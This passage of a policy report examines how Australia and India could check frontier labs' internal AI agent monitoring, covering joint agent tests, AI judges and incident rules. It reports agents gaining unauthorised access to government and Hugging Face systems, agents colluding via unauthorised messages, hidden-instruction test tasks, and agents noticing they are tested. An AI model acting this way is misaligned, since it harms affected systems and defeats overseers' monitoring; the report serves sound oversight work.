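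The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to have it operating in early 2026, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. In May 2026, however, ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy, a responsible AI specialist, would lead a team still "working to establish" it. In July, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released an internal plan that includes basic steps such as hiring technical staff, setting up computers and developing the ability to test AI.

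The institute's budget is A$29.9 million, according to the personal blog hey.paris, whose author doubts this is enough for such a broad remit. The author compares the institute with its British counterpart, which had hired more than 30 technical staff. By early December the Australian institute did not seem to have published an evaluation of any frontier model.

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website, affecting Services Australia, the agency that handles health and welfare payments. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found that OpenAI had been constructive since first contacting Services Australia, but that the timing and manner of that first disclosure were inadequate.

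The memorandum with Anthropic could not have helped, because OpenAI is not a party to it. Even if the agent had been Anthropic's, the memorandum would not have required the company to notify the Australian government.

The review also criticised the government. Its procedures for cyber incidents were designed for malicious attacks, and officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they didn't consider the wider implications early enough. An institute whose staff regularly read agent transcripts might have recognised the problem sooner. This is a good reason to build technical skill domestically, regardless of what the labs agree to share.

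PM&C recommended exchanging staff with frontier labs and considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents by a fixed deadline. It also wanted the government to keep encouraging labs to set up research and safety work in Australia, which it expected to increase the government's leverage over them. Investment could instead make the government timid, depending on whether Australia asks for information before or after a lab has committed its money. A lab still choosing between Sydney and Tokyo can go to whichever government asks for less, but once it has a large office in Sydney, it has more to lose from a dispute.

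On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would go beyond voluntary cooperation. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that AI companies would have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of frontier models, under a new regulator. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that the plan includes security controls both during development and after deployment. If parliament turns the plan into law, it could cover internal agents, but a rule about "third-party model evaluation" might require only more tests of the model.

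### The international network

Australia also belongs to a group of institutes that has run joint tests since 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The group now concentrates on measurement methods.

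UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not among them, although the network arranged to meet at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026.

The network has no power over labs, and its members have different interests. In February, NIST said the US institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. Members can learn a lot from each other about testing, but they are unlikely to use the network to put joint pressure on American companies.

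Its first joint exercise took place in November 2024. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes Australia's part in that exercise. The third, published in July 2025, was the largest up to that point and the first about agents.

### How the agent exercise worked

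Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise. Singapore led the tests on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The full report is in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

In Singapore's half, the institutes tested two anonymous models as agents. Model A was large and closed, meaning only its maker has the weights, and Model B was smaller and open. Both received the same 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most tasks came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The agents worked with imitation tools, such as a pretend email account, so they couldn't harm anyone.

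The tasks were of three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money, which the agent should ignore.
- The user asks for something harmless but leaves out a detail or overlooks a risk, for example by asking the agent to post a file of messages that includes a password. The agent should ask a question or leave out the secret.

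Two other models, C and D, judged from the record of each agent's actions whether it had passed. People who knew the language then judged the same records, using a main marking sheet that did not show the models' verdicts.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%. Their best results in any single language were about 57% and 35%. In the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, the highest pass rates reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that gives safe answers may still act unsafely when carrying out tasks.

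Model A passed 46% of cases, but it didn't necessarily do harm in the other 54%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some of the harmless tasks, couldn't operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. They were often clumsy as well as unsafe, and the pass rate combines the two. A government that plans to quote a pass rate should ask for separate rates for harm done, needless refusals and technical failures.

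Agents passed about 40% of the English tasks, compared with about 35% across all languages. With two models and 156 tasks, the margin of error on the English figure is five to six percentage points either way, so English may have had no real advantage. Model A did better in English than in other languages, but Model B did not.

### AI judges and human judges

The results for the judges are more relevant to internal safeguards, because a lab's automated monitor does much the same job.

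Model C disagreed with the human judges on about 23% of tasks on average, and Model D on about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both models were stricter than people in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. In one case, a model judge noted that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

These percentages don't apply to a lab's monitor today, because the judges were general models from 2025 or earlier, and a lab can use a much better model and adjust it for the purpose. Some of the "errors" were also matters of opinion, since people disagreed with each other about questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor. But the exercise shows how to test a monitor. Someone has to write down beforehand what counts as a failure, and someone has to read the same sessions as the monitor and reach an independent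 verdict.

It also shows that language matters. If a lab's agents handle material in Hindi or Kiswahili, an official in Delhi or Nairobi could reasonably ask whether the lab has tested its monitor in that language. Indian and Kenyan testers could help answer that question, which a team in San Francisco might never think to ask.

### Lessons from the hacking tests

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking half of the tests on two open models, E and F, using two public sets of puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results, and the choice of puzzle set mattered most. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of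 words), produced almost no extra successes.

Repeated attempts did matter. Each agent tried each puzzle ten times, and Model F solved 57% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. With only one attempt, luck would have largely determined whether each of those puzzles was marked as solved. The main results in Singapore's half came from a single run in each language, so an agent's behaviour on any one task there is weak evidence of what it would do next time.

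Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, also affected the results. The agents encountered them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends checking beforehand that every task can be solved. Reading transcripts is the best way to find such faults, but it is slow, and a new institute has to learn it by doing it.

The two published accounts of the hacking tests disagree about which model did worse at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. It is model E in the full report and model F in UK AISI's summary. The full report is more detailed and probably right. The mistake is minor, but outsiders can't rerun the tests to settle it, or check the institutes' other results, because the models are anonymous. Anonymity did help the institutes concentrate on method.

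Agents sometimes appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. In the English tasks, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test, which limits what any staged test can show. Internal logs are valuable partly because they record what agents did in real work.

### Where the network's guidance stops

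The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how outside evaluators should choose and run tests that software can grade. The guide advises them to decide first what they want to learn, then check that a test measures it. It also recommends comparing a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

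The guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which are the subjects closest to a lab's internal controls. The omission is understandable in a first guide for newcomers, and the network plans to give agents particular attention in later ones. Members have also published shorter pieces. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems and not only the models inside them, and Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. But the network doesn't yet offer a method that a government could use to examine a lab's monitoring.

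### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Singapore also hosts a scientific meeting that brings together Chinese, American and other researchers. More than a hundred people from 13 countries attended in May 2026. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which deals with outside scrutiny of labs much more directly than the joint tests do.

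It warns that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI inside their own companies, so that people may struggle to understand or verify the supervision. Among its research priorities are:

- secure ways for independent third parties to examine models
- methods to verify that AI systems used to supervise other AI systems are trustworthy
- secure infrastructure that tells outside authorities about internal deployments above a regulatory threshold
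- hardware that lets companies or states prove that they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets
- shared reporting of incidents

Contributors to the document included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, British and European officials, and an official from India's IT ministry. All took part as individuals, so a government can't treat the document as a promise by any company. A government can still quote it to a lab that says it is unreasonable for outsiders to know about internal deployment.

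Bengio and colleagues describe their text as a research agenda, not a policy document. It lists what scientists should work on, and usually nobody has a finished method for the items on it. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More research would not have helped OpenAI's staff pass on the warnings they already had before the Hugging Face break-in, but a rule with a deadline might have.

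### How much this reveals about internal safeguards

In a technical exchange under the Anthropic memorandum, Anthropic's engineers could show Australian staff how a monitor works and answer their questions. That would give the staff good reason to believe that the monitor exists. It would not give them the independent session count or the dated records they would need to check the monitor's coverage or operation.

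Britain might know more, but Australia would have to rely on what Britain told it. The joint tests didn't involve any lab's logs or monitors. They are mainly useful for assessing effectiveness, because they showed that AI judges can miss bad behaviour and produced ways to measure how often. They provided no information about the judges that labs use internally.

Many people who favour such cooperation would accept all this and still consider it a necessary first step. An institute with no experience couldn't use a lab's agent logs even if the lab offered full access. Its staff wouldn't know whether a strange session was sabotage, a faulty tool or a bad instruction, and they might not think to ask how the lab defines a session. The researchers who represented Australia in the third exercise have had to make such judgments. They came from several outside organisations, including the national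 science agency's data unit, CSIRO's Data61, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Australia would need to hire them, or people like them, for its institute to keep the skill.

Cooperation also builds trust, as it did for Britain's institute. A lab is more likely to open its records to testers who have already shown that they are competent and discreet. A government that starts by demanding records may never gain that trust.

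The argument is convincing on skill but weaker on access, because there is no public sign yet that exchanging methods has led any lab to show a middle power its internal monitoring. Voluntary ties can also become a reason to delay, since a minister asked what the government is doing, or a lab asked to do more, can point to the signed memorandum. Australia has avoided this so far by planning a law only seven months after it signed, though it did so in response to a break-in at a government website.

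The memorandum leaves room for separate arrangements, and Australia could use the first one to repeat the Singapore exercise inside Anthropic. Two or three Australian testers would read a few hundred real agent sessions at the company's office and record their own verdicts before seeing the monitor's. A random sample would contain hardly any bad sessions, so the testers should also read some that the monitor had flagged and some that an evaluator had staged. Anthropic would have to let them publish how many sessions they read in each of the three groups and how often their verdicts differed from the monitor's.

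## India's attempts from 2025 to 2026

India announced an AI safety institute ten months before Australia did, and its far larger numbers of users and engineers give it more bargaining power with labs. Its government has since published AI guidelines, collected promises from 13 companies and obtained access to an Anthropic model that few organisations may use. There is no public sign that any Indian official has learned from this how a frontier lab monitors its own agents.

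### An institute made of partners

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would follow a "hub and spoke" model. The hub would belong to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Universities, research institutes and companies would join it and carry out projects.

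IndiaAI, the government division that runs the mission, invited partners to apply between May and July 2025. Each partner was to set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would give each cell work suited to its expertise. The mandate is to develop tools and benchmarks for India, write guidelines, train people and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. IndiaAI's page about the institute lists no partners, staff or budget.

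Starting this way costs little because India already has good computer scientists at its universities. The arrangement suits research on topics such as bias in Hindi language models, but confidential work with a lab would be harder. A company that opens its agent logs will want to know who will read them, and it may hesitate if the logs go to a dozen campuses, each with its own students and computers. The hub could avoid this problem by choosing one cell for such work and keeping the records there.

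The mission had picked its first eight research projects before it announced the institute. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that they covered subjects such as privacy, bias, explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. In a second round, a committee chose five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes work on fake voices, forged signatures and videos, gender bias in language models for farming, and penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Penetration testing comes closest to checking a safeguard. Researchers could adapt its tools to test whether a monitor detects hostile behaviour, but only if a lab gave them access to its monitor.

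The budget is small. Another government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024) put the mission's five-year total at ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), of which ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2%, was for "Safe & Trusted AI". That was about $2.4 million at the time, and it has to cover the research projects as well as the institute. Australia gave its institute roughly eight times as much. The Indian figure predates the institute, however, and the mission may have given it more money since.

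A general shortage of funds can't explain this, because the mission didn't use all of even its reduced budget. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution reports in *India AI Mission* (2026) that the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore during the year. The cut was nearly 60 times the five-year allocation for safety. Roy and Kushe calculate in *India's AI Ecosystem* (2026) that the government released less than 4% of the approved total in the first two years.

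India's institute does not seem to have published a test of any frontier model, and nothing public suggests that it has examined a lab's internal safeguards. It might have done so confidentially, as Britain's institute might have, but unlike Britain's, it is not known to have agreements with labs or a large technical staff.

### Why India was still being told to get one

The Hindustan Times published *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* on October 1, 2026, well over a year after IndiaAI announced that India had one. In February 2026, an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau had also listed the institute among India's new bodies for governing AI.

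Both sides can be right, because they use the word "institute" for different things. The government has created a programme with a name, a mandate and a plan for partners. The Hindustan Times article is about organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them, and a country can have such a programme without having such an organisation.

In the foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the top official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote that the mission "has instituted" the institute. But the summary a few pages later recommends that the institute "should be resourced" to provide technical expertise.

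*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) praises the design of India's governance but argues that the country still lacks specialists "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". This is better evidence because Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, might have been expected to defend the official account. He headed the committee that drafted the guidelines, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

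The most likely explanation is that the institute is a network for funding and coordinating research, and that India has yet to build a permanent testing team. The institute's researchers have day jobs. A professor with students to teach can write a good benchmark over a year, but can't fly to San Francisco at short notice to spend three weeks reading agent transcripts.

### What the guidelines propose

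The November 2025 guidelines are voluntary. Ravindran's committee recommended that India regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, mostly through existing laws and regulators. It saw no need at that stage for a separate AI law.

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents that would draw on smaller ones run by regulators in each sector. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report harm confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The database would help officials learn what kinds of harm AI causes in India, and a classified part could hold intelligence about cyberattacks. The action plan lists the database as a medium-term task, after setting up institutions and adopting voluntary commitments.

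Reporting without penalties has worked well in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system that gives them some protection from punishment. Pilots value this protection because the regulator could otherwise suspend their licences. A lab in San Francisco that has little to fear from an Indian regulator gains little from a promise of leniency. The database could therefore collect useful reports from Indian banks and hospitals and almost none from frontier labs.

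The guidelines also use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires actual harm. OpenAI's staff saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. That would not have counted as an incident, although it's the kind of early warning other governments would most want.

Eight months before OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, the committee warned that advanced AI systems might create "covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that lead to a loss of control. It suggested monitoring, audit trails, human approval at critical points, and automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for people to follow. A good lab would use similar safeguards on its internal agents. But the committee focused mainly on critical sectors such as energy and finance, and its chapters on risk and accountability don't discuss agents that a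 lab runs internally.

The institute is supposed to carry out safety tests, and companies are encouraged to publish the results of their own. Firms that try out new systems in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial with some legal protection, would have to publish what they tested, which guardrails they used and what risks they saw. The committee also mentioned third-party audits and hearings before parliamentary committees. None of this gives officials the right to see a lab's records, although an Indian parliamentary committee could ask Anthropic the same questions that Liam Byrne's committee asked in Britain.

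In the guidelines, MeitY favours what it calls a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal rules into technology so that compliance is automatic and easy to check. The committee's examples are about labelling AI-made content and protecting personal data, but the approach could be useful for more than the committee intended. A daily hash of a lab's agent log would also fit it, and Indian officials who have built national digital systems for identity and payments would have little trouble understanding it.

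### Two promises from 13 companies

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Roy and Kushe report that thirteen companies, including foreign labs and Indian developers, joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there. The companies made two voluntary promises. The first was to share anonymised, aggregate findings about how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second was to improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures.

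Neither promise concerns internal agents or safeguards. Both reflect the Indian government's aim for the summit, which was to make AI useful to more people, and a government may reasonably care more about that than about a lab's logs. The promise on usage still establishes a helpful habit of counting, because a company that can count how many Indian customers use its model for coding can also count how many sessions its own agents ran last month. The promise on languages could also help if a company extended its tests to the monitors that read its agents' work, since AI judges in the joint exercise led from Singapore disagreed with people especially often in Hindi and Telugu.

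### How India got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) names Anthropic's 11 launch partners, all of them American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

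This worried India because hundreds of millions of Indians rely on government-backed systems for payments and identity, and attackers might soon have tools as good as Mythos. If American companies could use Mythos to search for flaws and Indian agencies couldn't, Indian systems would stay exposed for longer.

The US government then cut off even the companies' ordinary foreign customers. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Users in India and other countries lost access until July 1. Lawfare describes the arrangement since then as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

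Two days after the models came back, S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, confirmed that India was negotiating for access to Project Glasswing. He was "talking with American counterparts", which suggests he thought the decision was partly Washington's. He added that officials were already testing critical systems with the models they had, which he thought could do 60% to 70% of the job.

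India got access about seven months after the programme began. On November 3, ministry sources told reporters that the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber agency, could use Mythos. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the sources described a slow start, explaining that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". It is unclear which version CERT-In received or on what terms, and Anthropic has not published the details.

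The June order is a warning for any government that plans to rely on a lab's cooperation, because an official in Washington could suspend even a generous and sincere access agreement with Anthropic overnight. Evidence that India already held would be safer. If Anthropic had been sending CERT-In a daily hash of its agent log, the order might have stopped new hashes from arriving, but the old ones would have stayed in Delhi and remained useful.

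### What CERT-In can learn from using the model

CERT-In will use Mythos as a tool for finding software flaws. Its staff will give the model software to examine, then check whether the flaws it reports are real. They can learn from this how good the model is at finding bugs and how often it raises false alarms. They may also learn which requests Anthropic blocks.

None of that shows how Anthropic supervises the agents its own employees use, which may have a different model, permissions and monitor. CERT-In's access provides no evidence on three of the four kinds of claim, namely whether a log of internal sessions exists, what share of those sessions a monitor covers and whether the monitor ran all year. It helps a little, indirectly, with the fourth, effectiveness, because an agency that knows how well a model can attack software has a better idea of what the lab's defences must withstand.

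Britain's AI Security Institute received Mythos to evaluate its dangers and published its findings, whereas CERT-In has no known agreement to publish anything. Even if CERT-In did a similar evaluation, it would not examine Anthropic's internal controls.

Information may flow mostly from CERT-In to Anthropic. If CERT-In sends the code of a power company's control system to a model on Anthropic's computers, then Anthropic, and anyone who breaks into its systems, might learn where the power company is vulnerable. The ministry sources may have had this risk in mind when they spoke about the cure. CERT-In could reduce it by starting with open-source software, whose code is already public, or by getting Anthropic to agree to delete CERT-In's requests quickly.

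The access does create a useful working relationship. CERT-In's staff now presumably have contacts at Anthropic, and they will learn to read an agent's record of its work and notice when it strays from its task. They could ask those contacts for a promise that Anthropic will tell them within a day if one of its agents enters an Indian computer. India would have had more leverage to ask for this during the months of talks, but renewing the access may offer another chance.

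### The rules India has and the ones it is writing

India's strongest existing rule is a set of directions that CERT-In issued in April 2022. Companies, data centres and public bodies must report a long list of cyber incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them. The list includes unauthorised access to computers and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. Organisations must also keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days and hand them over if CERT-In orders it. Failure to comply can lead to a year in prison or a fine of up to ₹1 crore, roughly $110,000.

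CERT-In's guidance applies the directions to foreign companies that serve Indian users, even those without an office in the country. If a lab found that its agent had broken into a server in Mumbai, CERT-In could therefore argue that the lab had six hours to report it. California gives labs 15 days to report most incidents, and requires a report only when the harm is far more serious. The lab could reply that the directions were written for victims of attacks and for the services it sells in India, and no Indian court seems to have settled the question.

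The power to demand logs looks even more promising, because foreign governments usually can't get agent logs. But CERT-In has this power to help it respond to and prevent cyber incidents. Ordering a lab to hand over all its internal agent records, without any link to an attack on India, would require a very broad reading of that purpose. The logs are also probably in the United States. Several companies that sell virtual private networks objected to keeping the customer records these directions required, so in 2022 they removed their servers from India and continued serving Indian customers from abroad.

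The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed a narrower rule in late October 2026. Its draft would require telecom operators to have their boards approve an AI policy, set up governance and safety committees, and report serious AI incidents to TRAI. Labs would have no obligation to TRAI, but an operator that has to explain a failure in its network would have good reason to ask its AI supplier what went wrong.

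MeitY concluded in its 2025 guidelines that India did not need an AI law. On October 8, 2026, its minister, Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as saying that the paper's most important subject would be "safety related to AI use" and that industry would take the main responsibility for dealing with risks. On October 23, he argued that the risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

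Ministry officials seemed less keen. The sources who discussed Mythos in November preferred to let regulators such as TRAI set tighter rules for risky sectors, because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". By December 6 the consultation paper was about a month late, and MeitY was blaming developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The delay could help if officials are using it to add frontier labs to a paper that began with deepfakes, but it could also mean that they disagree.

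Each of these measures would need only a modest change to become useful for checking internal agents:

| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 | Who has to act | Change that would reach internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance guidelines | Voluntary | Companies that develop or use AI in India | Let the incident database accept unauthorised actions by a company's own agents, even without harm |
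| New Delhi commitments | Voluntary | The 13 companies | Include the companies' own agents in the usage figures they share |
| CERT-In's directions | Binding | Companies and public bodies, including foreign firms with Indian users | Issue guidance that a lab must report when its agent enters an Indian computer |
| TRAI's draft | Not yet in force | Telecom operators | Require contracts in which AI suppliers promise to tell operators about relevant incidents |
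| Planned AI law | No public draft | Not yet known | Define "use" to include use within the company that built the model |

Changing CERT-In's guidance would be the quickest option because it needs neither a new law nor a lab's consent. A lab might challenge the change, but it would then have to argue in public that it should not be required to disclose breaking into an Indian company.

### Binding oversight or rules for deployment only

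Indian experts disagree about whether a law should apply to frontier labs at all. Two of them set out the main positions in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator "with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay the release of an unsafe model. He argues that industry-run bodies can agree on common methods but can't hold their own members to account. He also thinks India needs such powers before it has frontier labs of its own, because foreign models may fail in ways that depend on Indian languages, accents, castes and religions. Padmanabhuni describes himself as a specialist in AI testing, so compulsory tests might bring him business, but his point about industry bodies is valid regardless.

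Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary and impose binding rules only on the deployment of AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring, lending, insurance or public services. He argues that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and that a broad AI law would mostly burden Indian start-ups and the Indian offices of foreign firms that build on those models. He would reconsider if an Indian lab began training at the frontier, or if a system deployed in India caused widespread harm.

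Mangalwedhe is right that India should protect small firms from paperwork meant for large ones. But parliament could do this by exempting every company whose spending on AI development falls below a high threshold. His two conditions also miss the danger from internal agents. Suppose an agent inside an American lab escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers in Chennai. His approach would still place no binding rule on the lab, because no Indian lab has trained a frontier model and nobody has deployed the agent in India. Something similar has already happened in Australia, where an agent reached a Medicare website.

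Padmanabhuni's list of powers also has a gap, because the power to delay a release doesn't cover a model that a lab has been using internally for months and may never release. Of his four powers, investigating incidents is the most relevant to internal agents, provided the regulator can ask about events abroad.

A more practical objection to binding oversight is that India may not be ready to carry it out. In March 2024 MeitY told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. It had no obvious way to judge the applications. A regulator without technical staff would also struggle to judge a lab's monitoring records. Ravindran and Joshi's proposals avoid some of this problem by combining compulsory incident reports with independent checks and the experts to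 do them.

India could make a few duties binding on the largest labs now, without settling the whole argument first. These could include reporting break-ins and answering written questions truthfully. Tests and permission requirements could wait until India has people who can judge the results. The European Union's powers go much further, but they also began with a request for documents.

### How much India can ask for

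AI labs that hope to reach most of the world's population cannot ignore India. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT each week, more than in any country except the United States. Anthropic says India is also the second-largest market for Claude.

India has less leverage than its user numbers suggest, though, because most of these users pay little or nothing. OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans in November 2025. If, hypothetically, 3% of 100 million users paid $5 a month, the lab would earn $180 million a year, less than 0.4% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion. Labs value India mainly for what it may be worth later, so blocking sales would threaten their future revenue more than their current revenue. Business customers add to the total, but many of them are software firms that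 now depend on these models and would be the first to complain about a ban.

India's engineers are a more unusual advantage. Its technology industry employs more than five million people, who are customers for coding agents and possible recruits for the labs, and who could also staff a testing body. Few middle powers could spare a hundred people from their technology industries who are able to read agent transcripts. India could, and hiring them would cost a small part of the money that the IndiaAI Mission leaves unspent each year.

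The government is also a customer. Anthropic is working with the National e-Governance Division to modernise public services and with CERT-In on cyber defence, and it plans to open an "applied frontier lab" in India by early 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026). A contract for public services can require evidence that no regulator has the power to demand. For example, the contract could require Anthropic to report each month what share of its internal agent sessions reached a monitor, with a penalty for false reports.

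If staff at the planned lab use internal agents, some internal deployment will also take place in India, where officials can question those staff under Indian law. India could ask how many sessions staff started there and how many a monitor reviewed. The numbers would be small enough for a few testers to check properly. The sessions might not be typical of the company, since a lab that works on applications probably won't let its agents change how the next Claude model is trained. But if the same logging system covers Bengaluru and San Francisco, a test in one would be some evidence about the other. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic left such details for later, and India can still raise them before the lab opens.

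Pressure from Washington limits all of this. In April 2025, while trying to avoid American tariffs, India abolished a 6% tax on online advertising that fell mostly on American companies. A demand for records is easier to defend than a tax, but Indian trade negotiators may still not want to defend one. India also depends on the US government's goodwill for access to the best models, as the June order showed.

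India can practise checking agent safeguards at its own AI companies without foreign permission. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises computing for Indian companies that build their own models, such as Sarvam AI. Takshashila Institution puts the subsidies at over ₹1,100 crore, with more than 85% going to developers of Indian models. The total is well above what the government had released to the mission by May 2026, so much of it had probably been promised but not yet paid. Support for the first four start-ups also includes government investment in return for shares, which gives officials a second reason, besides the subsidies, to ask how these companies work.

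These developers' agents are less capable than those of frontier labs, but the developers can still use them to write code and keep logs of what they do. The government can require both a log and a monitor as a condition of the subsidy. Because it helps pay for the chips, it would also have a separate record of how many hours they ran, which it lacks for any American lab. The safety institute could compare that record with a developer's own count of agent sessions, then read a few hundred sessions chosen at random. Training runs would use many of the same chip-hours, so the comparison would be rough at first. After a year, the institute would know which questions produce useful answers, and its staff would have experience with this work before asking to do it at Anthropic.
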